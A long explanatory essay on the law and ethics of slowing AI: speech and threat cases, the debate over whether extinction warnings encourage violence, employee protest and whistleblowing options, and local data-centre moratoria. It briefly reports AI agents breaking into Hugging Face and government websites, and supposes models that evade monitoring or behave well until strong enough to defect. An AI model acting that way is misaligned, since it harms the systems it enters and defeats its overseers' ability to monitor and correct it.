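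*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) arose from a boycott of white merchants that Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began in 1966 to win racial equality. Watchers stood outside the shops and wrote down the names of Black customers who went in, and organisers read out the names at meetings and printed them. A few people also committed violence, including firing shots at houses. Charles Evers, an official of the NAACP, a civil rights group, told an audience that anyone caught going into a boycotted shop would get their neck broken. The merchants sued, and a state court awarded them about $1.25 million.

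The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Speech stays protected even if it may "embarrass others or coerce them into action", so the organisers were entitled to publish the names. The merchants could recover only what they had lost through violence or other unlawful acts. To hold someone liable for belonging to a group in which others had been violent, they would have to show that the group had unlawful aims and that the individual specifically intended to further them. Evers's remark didn't meet the *Brandenburg* test, since the state court had found no violence following it. The justices added that if violence had followed, his liability would have been a substantial question.

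Under *Claiborne*, PauseAI isn't liable for a crime just because the person who committed it once posted on its chat server, but an organiser who directed, authorised or ratified the crime would be. The law is less settled on whether organisers can be liable for negligence. A federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi let a police officer sue a protest organiser on that basis after an unidentified demonstrator injured him, although a lower court later rejected the claim.

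*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) deals with true threats, which are serious expressions of intent to commit unlawful violence. Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts when she blocked him. Some messages suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She grew afraid to walk alone and cancelled performances. Colorado convicted him of stalking after a trial in which the court asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court vacated the conviction by seven votes to two, holding that prosecutors must show the speaker was at least reckless, meaning he knew of a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence and sent them anyway. Prosecutors don't have to show that he meant to frighten anyone or planned to do anything.

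Harassment laws can cover repeated conduct that includes no threats. The federal stalking statute applies to someone who uses the mail or the internet, with intent to harass or intimidate, for a course of conduct that causes substantial emotional distress. In California, a victim can get a court order against repeated conduct that seriously alarms or harasses them and serves no legitimate purpose. Sending one engineer fifty messages a night could qualify, but publishing dozens of critical articles about her employer wouldn't.

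A company might also sue for interference with its contracts. It would generally have to show that the campaigner knew of a contract and deliberately caused someone to break or disrupt it. Urging an engineer to resign is usually safe, because most American employees may leave whenever they like. California courts require some independently unlawful act, such as a threat or fraud, to hold an outsider liable for persuading an employee to leave. But a campaigner who gets the engineer to hand over confidential files as she leaves could expose both of them to a lawsuit.

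British law gives campaigners less freedom. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, intentionally encouraging a crime is an offence even if the crime was not imminent and nobody committed it. Protesters also commit an offence if they harass people at home to change what they do. After a long campaign against animal laboratories, Parliament made it a crime to use unlawful acts to drive away a laboratory's suppliers or customers, but no equivalent law protects AI companies.

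### Four sentences

The First Amendment protects the prediction "AI will kill us all" regardless of whether it is right or how many people it frightens.

"The people building AI are murderers, and they'll get what's coming to them" is nasty but usually protected. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a young man told a rally that if the army gave him a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Supreme Court treated this as crude political exaggeration. A judge would view the sentence about AI builders differently if someone sent it every night to one researcher who had asked them to stop.

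"Someone should attack the homes of AI executives" advocates a crime, but it names no particular victim or time. It would therefore ordinarily fail *Brandenburg*'s imminence requirement, and the speaker would probably escape punishment. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* reports that the man charged with firebombing Altman's home in April 2026 had earlier suggested "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs" in an online chat, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive. Taken alone, that remark would be hard to prosecute as incitement. A moderator can still delete it and ban him, because the First Amendment restrains only governments.

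The last sentence names an executive, gives a home address and tells people to attack the house at nine tonight. If the speaker shouts it to an angry crowd a few streets away, it is close to a textbook case of incitement. If he sends it to the executive, it is very likely a true threat. If he asks a particular friend to carry out the attack, he may be guilty of solicitation, which doesn't require prosecutors to prove that the attack was imminent. If he posts it as an obvious joke to three followers, it might be none of these, though the police would still be right to visit him.

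### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

After the attack on his home, Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", and mentioned an unflattering article about him. He later said he regretted his choice of words. He also called on people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026) reported that in the same post he described fear and anxiety about AI as "justified".

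Others put more of the blame on people who warn of extinction. Wes Martin argued in RealClearMarkets that presenting every advance as a possible end of humanity creates the panic that leads to attacks. He quoted Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, who asked how long the people fuelling AI panic expect to avoid responsibility for radicalisation. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argued that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk, and so become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. She also held industry leaders responsible, since they make many of the most apocalyptic statements. The experts Combs (2026) interviewed for *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* held them responsible too, and thought that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

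Platformer replied that Altman had helped cause the alarm he was now asking the public to calm. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Platformer argued that if this is true, people should be expected to panic (non-violently). OpenAI had also lobbied against some of the laws that would let the public respond to the threat.

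Zvi objected most to the claim that, because a believer might turn violent, nobody should say AI might kill everyone. If the warning is true, people need to hear it, and if it is false, critics should show why. He also described a trap set by some supporters of faster AI, who say that anyone who warns of extinction but condemns violence must be a coward or a liar. But an attack can be wrong and useless however high the stakes. Killing a chief executive, for instance, would leave the company's models, staff and compute in place, and its rivals untouched.

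In a 2023 article in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The engineer John Alioto called this violent rhetoric in a debate with Shapira, *Was Yudkowsky's "Destroy A Rogue Data Center" Comment a Call For Violence?*. Shapira answered that any strictly enforced treaty implies force against those who break it. Alioto's better point was that the article made no exception for countries that had never signed the treaty. Whatever the policy's merits, Yudkowsky was asking governments to act, and this gives private readers no licence to attack anyone.

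Karpf, who studies political communication, argued against treating all critics of AI as one movement, because residents who object to a data centre at a zoning meeting have practically nothing in common with a man who throws a firebomb. He thinks a company that overrides lawful opposition makes violence more likely, and gives the example of the Luddites, who smashed machines at a time when unions were illegal. The man charged over the attack on Altman's home had said in an interview that people must first "exhaust all our peaceful means". That fits Karpf's argument, though one suspect's remark is weak evidence for it.

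This dispute mixes three questions. The first is whether a speaker committed incitement, and a general warning of extinction is not incitement. The second is whether the warning contributed to an attack. It may have in this case, since the suspect read Yudkowsky and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's server. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, however, and Zvi points out that the suspect may have joined because he was already frightened. His manifesto also used a phrase from an optimistic essay by Amodei, so whatever influenced him included the industry's own writing. The third question is whether belief in a coming catastrophe predicts violence, and it is a poor predictor. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times, and almost none of them attack anybody.

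Causal influence doesn't settle whether a speaker is morally responsible. One of Zvi's readers objected that drunk drivers go to prison for deaths they didn't intend but could have foreseen. But a sincere warning about a real danger has a great deal of value that could justify the risk, unlike drunk driving. Speakers can fairly be asked to avoid adding risk for no benefit. Zvi accepts "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" from someone who believes it, because it describes cause and effect, but he objects to saying that the labs brought an attack on themselves. He was also appalled that the San Francisco Standard printed Altman's address in an article about his home being a target, which can put someone in danger without any apocalyptic rhetoric.

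### Using accidents and job losses to win a ban

Two papers in the journal *Philosophy of AI* consider a more troubling way to change people's minds. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) suggest that safety work that prevents small AI accidents could be a mistake, because the public is unlikely to support a ban on dangerous research until it has seen AI do harm. On this view, it might be better to let the accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

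Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies can describe a small accident as a fault they have fixed, and a very large one may come too late. The most dangerous systems might behave well until they are strong enough not to need to, which would leave no warning.

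The paper proposes using job losses instead. Rapid automation could anger workers in many countries at once, and labour movements know how to organise across borders. Slow automation would be less useful, because people would find other work or blame themselves for failing to retrain. The paper therefore suggests that, in the short run, people who want a ban might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

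Sterri and Skjelbred call their own strategy "ethically dubious", but less dubious than allowing accidents. They argue that society generally lets firms replace workers with machines because almost everyone gains in the long run. This defence is weaker than it looks, because people accept job losses for the sake of those gains, whereas this plan would allow the losses in order to make people angry, and withhold help so that they stay angry. Sterri and Skjelbred also list ways the plan could raise the risk of catastrophe. For example, skilled people who lose their jobs might misuse AI, and economic distress might bring to power authoritarians who won't cooperate on a treaty.

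Another objection is that dangerous AI could arrive before mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will pay for stronger models only if earlier ones make money, so automation should come first. That reply is less reassuring now that companies use their best models internally to build the next ones.

Campaigners can talk about past harm without allowing any new harm. Hunter Glenn, a copywriter who lost his job soon after his employer adopted AI tools, joined a protest outside Anthropic in July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026). He said he worried even more about the threat to civilisation. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that same month, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled. It is ordinary advocacy for organisers to use such events openly.

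Deliberately letting the harm happen would also require secrecy. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that nobody can convincingly exploit an accident after doing nothing to prevent it, or lead a workers' revolt after helping to automate the jobs. One group would have to speed up automation while a second, apparently unconnected group organised the people who lost their jobs. Those workers might well support a ban, but without knowing that some of its advocates had helped to put them out of work.

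## What employees can do from inside a company

Employees can slow an AI company more directly than outside campaigners can, because the company needs their labour and gives them access to its systems. But unlike outsiders, they must generally follow its lawful instructions, keep its secrets and avoid working against it while taking its pay. Most Americans work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason unless a statute forbids it. Whether they can safely object, refuse or report therefore depends mostly on whether a statute protects them.

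### Objecting and petitioning

An employee who tells a manager that a training run is dangerous breaches no duty, but the manager can ignore the warning. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

Objecting can also be risky. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation is a warning to everyone still at the company.

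Employees have more protection when they act together. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not the employees have a union. A petition about pay, hours or safety at work clearly qualifies, but one about a product's effects on the rest of the world may not. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed employees to take up wider political issues that affect them as employees, but said that at some point the connection with their jobs becomes too weak. A petition to protect colleagues who raise safety concerns is therefore more likely to qualify than one that asks only for a smaller model. The Act also excludes supervisors, and the courts have excluded managers who make policy, so many senior researchers have no section 7 rights.

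The best-known employee petition about AI succeeded at Google in 2018. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google's part in it became public that March. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that about 3,000 employees had signed a letter against it by April. The total later passed 4,000. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles.

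Belfield attributes such victories partly to bargaining power, meaning the ability to harm the other side's interests if it won't agree. AI specialists were scarce, and some with little experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year, so Google had good reason to keep them happy.

The petition changed what Google did, but probably did much less to delay the technology. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including Palantir, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 disputes over AI and found that success was often partial or reversible.

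The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown. Their stated reasons were that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They were not opposing their employers, since Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it too.

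Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that employees had urged the government to slow AI down, which overstates their request. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

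The letter soon had 1,224 signatures, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Zvi quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which was easy for them because it asked nothing of either company. Its request went to the US government, whereas the Maven petitioners wanted something their own chief executive could grant. In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he thought it would let China catch up, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

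### Refusing a task and going on strike

An employee who refuses a lawful task breaches her duty to follow instructions, and the company can usually fire her for it. In California, an employer may not punish someone for refusing to do something illegal, according to a guide to section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code (Smith, 2026). This rule doesn't protect an employee who refuses a task only because she thinks it is dangerous.

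However, some dangerous tasks are now illegal. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If a training run would breach the company's framework, an engineer who refuses to start it could argue that she is refusing to break the law. She would need to point to something specific in the framework, because many frameworks leave a lot to the company's judgment.

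Employees can also strike. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven non-union workers walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop, and the Supreme Court held that section 7 protected them. An employer can't fire people for a lawful strike over pay or conditions, but it can hire permanent replacements. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors took part in a one-day walkout over sexual harassment. Belfield credits it with helping to end forced arbitration for full-time staff. A strike to stop a training run would be harder to protect, for the same reason that a petition against one would be.

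The law gives partial strikes less protection. Suppose ten engineers refuse to work on one dangerous run but do all their other work and draw full pay. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, generally regards this as trying to stay on the payroll while setting their own terms, which section 7 doesn't protect. The engineers might therefore be legally safer stopping work altogether, although that would disrupt the company much more.

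Strikers must also take reasonable care of the employer's property. *Glacier Northwest v. Teamsters* (2023) arose when drivers for a concrete company in Washington state stopped work while their trucks were full of wet concrete. They brought the trucks back, some without telling anyone, and the company had to empty them before the concrete set, which saved the trucks but wasted the concrete. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that federal labour law did not block the company's lawsuit because, on the facts the company alleged, the union had failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable and imminent danger to the company's property. The justices accepted that a strike may cost an employer money, and even spoil perishable goods, without losing legal protection.

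A strike is less likely to ruin a training run than a load of wet concrete, because developers save copies of the model as they go and can resume from the latest. Engineers who announce a strike and hand over their monitoring duties cause delay, which is a normal aim of a strike. But if they walk out when their absence will wreck equipment or leave a dangerous model unsupervised, they risk a lawsuit like Glacier's.

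### Resigning, quietly or in public

Employees who resign no longer have to do the work, but they still have a duty of confidentiality. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues note that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law would have given him little help.

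An employee who resigns quietly deprives the company of one person's work, but one who resigns publicly can have a far larger effect. Fortune reported that Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic reached more than 100 million people overnight. Amodei published his first essay on pacing within days, Altman said he would match its commitments, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models later in September. Coxon's posts don't explain all of this, because AI companies also disclosed several new break-ins by their agents that month, including some at government websites, and Amodei had already signed the July letter.

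Resigning also has a drawback for the person's cause, because someone who has left can't see the next training run. Staff can sometimes say nearly as much without leaving. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic had no plan yet. Less senior staff may not feel as free to speak publicly.

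### Reporting to an authority

An employee can report her company to a regulator, disclosing its secrets to someone with the power to act on them. American whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of lawbreaking. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter that these laws did not protect them enough, because many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

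SB 53 partly fills this gap. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's transparency rules for frontier AI. They also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports. She may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with authority to investigate.

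Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk more narrowly than the term suggests, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

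A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That clearly includes safety evaluators, but it may not include people like Coxon, who worked on pretraining, even though they may be the first to notice that something is wrong.

Section 1102.5 covers employees outside the safety team, but only when they report suspected lawbreaking, internally or to the government. The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* that a report counts even if the recipient, such as an engineer's manager, already knows about the violation.

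SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the employee monthly on any investigation and send summaries to its officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, and one who wins a lawsuit under the whistleblower rules can recover her legal fees, as CalMatters notes. Reports that reach the attorney general are exempt from public-records requests.

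A federal bill, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. It would protect employees, former employees and independent contractors who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

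British law is already broader in one respect, because it covers dangers even when they are legal. Since 1998 it has protected workers who reasonably believe they are disclosing, in the public interest, a likely danger to anyone's health or safety. Google DeepMind's staff in London can rely on this protection.

### Leaking to the press

Journalists can't stop a training run, and they have no duty to keep the company's secrets. SB 53 doesn't list them among the people an employee may tell. Section 7 protects some conversations with reporters about working conditions, and British law protects leaks to the press in limited circumstances, such as an exceptionally serious failure. Otherwise, an employee who gives a reporter confidential documents can expect to be fired and perhaps sued.

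Trade-secret law also treats reports and leaks differently. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosure to a newspaper, and a report about a danger that breaks no law may not qualify either.

How the employee obtained the documents also matters. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't violated the federal computer-misuse statute, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. An employee who copies a file she is entitled to open is therefore probably not committing a computer crime, though she may be breaking her contract. If she uses a colleague's password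 to open a restricted folder, she may well be committing a computer crime.

The effect of a leak depends mainly on what the employee discloses. A memo showing that executives ignored a warning can inform the public without helping anyone build AI. Technical details might help a competitor catch up. Leaking the model weights would give other people the system she was worried about, and she could not undo it.

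### Working slowly and spoiling work

A deliberate slowdown has less legal protection than a strike. In *Elk Lumber* (1950), workers who loaded railway cars did less each day after a pay cut, and the labour board upheld their dismissal. They had kept taking wages for work they had decided not to do. By contrast, an engineer who insists on every check in the company's safety policy is doing her job, even if this delays a run by a week. But if she invents faults to investigate, or tells her manager that a two-day job needs two weeks, she is deceiving the company about why the work is late.

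Secretly spoiling work is much more serious. It clearly breaches the duty of loyalty, and no whistleblower law protects it. The federal computer-misuse statute makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer system without authorisation, which can include impairing its data. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who had deleted company backups and other files before resigning. He argued that deleting files was part of his job, but the court found that nobody had authorised him to do this damage.

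### One engineer and one training run

Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that Coxon asked researchers at the labs whether they were prepared to launch advanced reinforcement-learning runs without fully understanding the resulting systems. Suppose an engineer at a large Californian lab faces this choice on a Thursday, and her team will start such a run on Monday. She thinks the model may learn to evade monitoring, and nobody has done an evaluation that the company's published framework requires.

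An employee who objects to a training run can tell her manager what she knows and leave the decision to him. If he delays the run for an evaluation, she has caused the delay only by persuading him.

If she refuses to launch the run, the company loses her help but knows why, and it can ask someone else. Because the company has not done the evaluation, she can say she is refusing to take part in a violation of SB 53. If it had done the evaluation but she distrusted the result, she would probably be refusing a lawful instruction.

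An employee who reports a training run to the attorney general discloses it without the company's consent. Whether she is legally protected depends on her job and what she reasonably believes. She may keep the report secret from her manager, but she hasn't misled him about the run. The attorney general can also check her claims and hear the company's side.

An employee who leaks gives the same information to people who have less authority and can't be required to keep it confidential. Even so, if the information is true, the company can respond publicly, and it still knows the real state of its own model.

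If she corrupts the training data, the company goes on believing that the run is sound. Her colleagues will draw conclusions from false results and may base safety decisions on them. In the other cases, the company, or an authority entitled to overrule it, could still make an informed choice, but here she has made the choice herself and hidden it. Corrupting the run is so different because she deceives the people responsible for the model about the model itself. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the difference, since an anonymous report is secret too.

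### When the danger is extreme

Some people would make an exception if the danger were great enough. Suppose the engineer thinks the run, which starts tonight, has a 10% chance of killing millions of people. Her manager has dismissed her warning, and no official will read her report before morning. The company's interest in its property is trivial compared with those lives, and she never agreed to help endanger them. If deceiving the company is the only way to prevent the disaster, it seems perverse to say that loyalty forbids it.

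An engineer who corrupts a training run because she thinks it is catastrophic may be wrong, and others could make the same mistake. Suppose each of 1,000 engineers has a 1% chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that a run is catastrophic. If their errors are independent and each would act alone, the chance that at least one of them corrupts a harmless run is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. Real engineers' errors are not independent, because they talk to one another, but if anyone may act on private certainty, the decision is still left to whoever is most alarmed.

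The benefit may also be small. If her company has a quarter of frontier inputs and loses two weeks' work, the formula for direct delay gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 months, or about four days, even if nobody makes up any of the loss. A corrupted model may also behave in ways its developers don't expect. If they find out what she did, they will probably restrict access for the people who worry most about safety and are best placed to notice the next problem.

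These objections lose some of their force if the run would end in disaster tonight, since gaining four days could then matter a great deal. But an engineer who can corrupt a run can often stop it openly and immediately tell everyone what she has done and why. Stopping it without authority might still be illegal, and the company might restart the run within an hour. Secret corruption could gain more time, but only by preventing anyone from finding out whether she is mistaken. Extreme danger is therefore a much stronger argument for an open stop than for deception.

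Companies could make the dilemma less common by giving named engineers the authority to halt any run for a day while someone else reviews it. An engineer who had that authority and corrupted the run anyway would find it very hard to explain why.

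## Blocking projects through permits, courts and legislatures

A resident who wants to stop a data centre can't block it herself, but she can ask the county board to refuse to rezone the land. If the board refuses, the project on that site is usually over. An open letter rarely achieves as much, but her request is still advocacy because the board made the decision, and the developer had a chance to answer her and can appeal or submit a better plan.

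This reasoning is weaker for the delay before a decision. A lawsuit takes up the developer's time and money from the day someone files it, even if a judge later dismisses it. Someone who files only to cause that delay isn't really asking for a decision.

### From the first hearing to a moratorium

Most disputes begin with zoning. A developer who wants to build on farmland usually needs the local government to rezone it or grant a special permit. A planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and elected officials then vote, sometimes against the recommendation. In July 2024 Fort Worth's zoning commission narrowly opposed a $750 million data centre campus, but the city council approved it two months later, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Where the zoning already permits data centres, opponents may have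 no vote to influence. Charlotte, North Carolina, allows them by right in eight zoning districts, according to TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026).

Many large projects also need an environmental review. Officials study the likely effects on water, air, noise and electricity, publish a draft and take public comments. The review doesn't usually forbid a project, but it can reveal a problem that justifies refusing a permit or attaching conditions. If officials ignore a serious problem, opponents have grounds for an appeal.

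On appeal, a judge mostly considers whether officials followed the law, not whether the data centre is a good idea. Prince William County, Virginia, approved the Digital Gateway, a $24.7 billion plan for land near Manassas battlefield, and opponents filed at least three lawsuits. A judge dismissed one in October 2024. In August 2025, a court voided the rezoning because the county hadn't properly advertised the hearing, which it must do so that residents know when to attend. QTS, one of the two developers, abandoned the project in July 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Opponents face stricter limits in England, where they have six weeks to challenge a planning permission and must first convince a judge that their case is arguable.

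Voters sometimes decide on data centres directly. On 3 November 2026, they considered 41 local measures on data centres in ten states and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many were narrower than a ban, for example a cap on projects above 25 megawatts (MW) or a 180-day pause. Voters can also replace officials, as in Warrenton, Virginia, where in 2024 residents voted out every council member who had supported an Amazon data centre.

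A local moratorium usually stops officials from accepting new applications while they write better rules. Marion County, Indiana, paused data centres until the end of 2027 and set up a committee to study them. Therese Dorau, whose institute at Indiana University tracks these measures, said in Indiana Public Media's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026) that a responsible moratorium gives time for research and isn't a permanent decision. Developers with final approvals can often still build, because state law may give them a vested right to do so under the old rules. Pima County, Arizona, adopted a 120-day pause that did not cover the two projects residents had complained about.

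### New York and Maine

On 14 July 2026, New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. In Executive Order 62, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing most incomplete permit applications from data centres of 50 MW or more while another agency studies their effects. The pause lasts up to a year. It doesn't apply to local permits, or to data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

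New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, with a 20 MW threshold, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Debtwire, *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs*, 2026). Hochul had until the end of the year to sign it, veto it or ask for changes (WXXI News, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026).

Maine's legislature passed a bill in April that would have paused permits for data centres of 20 MW or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In her veto message (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026), Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" but objected that the bill made no exception for a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in Jay. The town had worked on the project for two years and expected at least 100 permanent jobs. Legislators failed to override the veto, so Maine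 has no moratorium, although both the legislature and the governor favoured one.

### Counting the bans, the billions and the laws

Published counts of local data center restrictions differ by a factor of almost five. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm's alert, counted more than 100 local governments with restrictions in August. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) had already reported more than 300 bans and moratoria since 2023. Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* counted nearly 500 communities through September, including some whose pauses had expired.

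Part of the difference is timing, since most of the restrictions date from 2026. The totals also depend on which measures are counted. Of the 50 restrictions in Indiana, 32 are moratoria, 14 are ordinances that regulate data centres and four are bans. Indiana therefore adds 4 to a national total that counts only bans, 36 to one that also counts moratoria, and 50 to one that counts every restriction. Some trackers also include proposals. The campaign group Food & Water Watch counted at least 26 measures "passed or proposed" in California since June, according to CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026).

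The best-known estimate of the money involved is from Data Center Watch, which found that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion over about two years, ending in March 2025. In August 2026, McGuireWoods presented the $64 billion total as the effect of the 100 local restrictions, though most of them came after that period. By coincidence, Relae, which also tracks cancellations, estimated that opponents stopped $64 billion of projects in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae's figure covers 16 projects. Local governments formally denied seven and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five.

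The table compares these figures with others from Fortune (2026), Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

| Period | Estimated value | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | $64 billion | Projects blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
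| 2025 | $156 billion | 48 projects blocked or stalled | Fortune |
| January to March 2026 | $130 billion | 75 projects blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
| April to June 2026 | $68 billion | 45 projects blocked or delayed | TechSpot |
| July to September 2026 | $64 billion | 16 projects cancelled (Relae) | McLaren |
| July to September 2026 | $130 billion | Projects cancelled (Heatmap Pro) | Random Lengths News |

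None of these figures measures how much computing power AI companies lost. One Arizona project accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion that Data Center Watch first listed as blocked. The developer, Tract, withdrew that project in May 2024 and announced a similar one nearby three months later. Data Center Watch also warns that power supply, finance and the wider market affect these projects, so the delays can't all be attributed to opponents.

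States have passed many laws on data centres too, though few of them stop construction. Debtwire counted 30 laws in 16 states between January and 14 June 2026. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counted 47 by the end of July, but included resolutions and measures from some sessions that began in 2025. Sixteen of the 47 imposed new regulations, nine reduced incentives and twelve called for data or studies. Arizona's three-year moratorium applies to tax credits, not construction.

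SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, checked local moratoria against the records of thousands of projects. It found that the moratoria, including New York's pause, were likely to delay only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts (GW). SemiAnalysis forecasts that 38 GW will come online in the United States in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). The three projects equal about 6% of that, so the formula for direct delay gives a short delay, even before accounting for developers building elsewhere. Michigan has 45 moratoria but almost no planned projects. SemiAnalysis left out a pause in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits for data centres.

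These results are compatible with Heatmap Pro's $130 billion figure, because many cancelled projects were early proposals, while most capacity due in 2027 is already under construction. Opposition may therefore affect later years more. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), based on satellite images, reports that construction starts fell 28% in the third quarter, then recovered in October. Nine states, with 41% of planned capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause.

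### Does it matter why someone objects?

Data Center Watch found that most opponents have local concerns. Some also fear AI itself. According to Bernard, opposition to AI is a common motive among activists but almost absent from state bills.

The two kinds of opponent can work together for a while, but they want different things. A resident worried about her bills may be satisfied if the developer pays for its own power or builds in the next county, but neither helps someone who wants to slow AI. Developers can weaken the opposition by fixing local problems. The Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that OpenAI published new commitments to the communities around its data centres soon after the elections.

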